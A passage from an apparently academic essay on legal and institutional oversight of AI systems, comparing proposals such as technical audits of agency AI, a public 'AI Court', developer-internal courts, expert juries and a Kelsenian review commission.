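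*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with government agencies that use AI themselves, proposes that technical auditors assess the systems while courts check whether the agency followed the proper procedure. Courts and the legislature would keep the power to define what an audit requires. In the invented case, the ministry would have to commission an audit of each new edition before making it binding. Judges could easily check whether it had done so, and a public authority would take responsibility for the tests. But auditors can follow every step and still approve a useless test.

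*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which citizens help write a constitution for AI systems. An "AI Court" would hear complaints that a system had violated it, and developers would have to train new models on both the constitution and the court's rulings. Citizens who thought a model was dangerous could finally bring a case. But a court that decides what every developer must build into its models is making general rules, which Kelsen's negative legislator could not do. The statute that gave it this power would also need constitutional review. Abiri presents the plan as a thought experiment without a finished institutional design, and thinks the rulings would be more useful for training new models than for controlling those already in use.

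In *Courts for AI Constitutions*, Darmon and Reed (2026) propose putting the court inside the company. Five to seven full-time staff would interpret the principles that a developer has written for its own models, choose cases that users had flagged, and publish their reasons. Darmon and Reed argue that outsiders lack the technical knowledge and cannot change a model's weights. They contrast their plan with Meta's external Oversight Board, which decided fewer than 250 cases in five years. An internal court might improve a model's behaviour more quickly than a public court could. But it would be a flawed check on the developer, because the developer's own employees would be judging its conduct. Kelsen saw the same flaw in Schmitt's presidential guardian. Darmon and Reed leave room for outside members, but the company would still have to agree to them.

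The Regulatory Review's *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation* argues for juries of experts and professional peers in complex AI cases. Such juries could help with disputed facts in an American trial. But for the most powerful models, the developer's professional peers would often be its competitors or former colleagues.

Articles 12 and 94 of the 1920 constitution gave the final decision on land reform to a commission of judges, administrative officials and experts. A similar commission could decide disputes over individual model tests, with the experts voting on the outcome instead of only advising. Parliament would probably have to amend the constitution to create it, because Article 94 otherwise separated the courts from the administration. The Constitutional Court could remain the only body able to annul the Act, while the commission decided whether a developer had to repeat a test.
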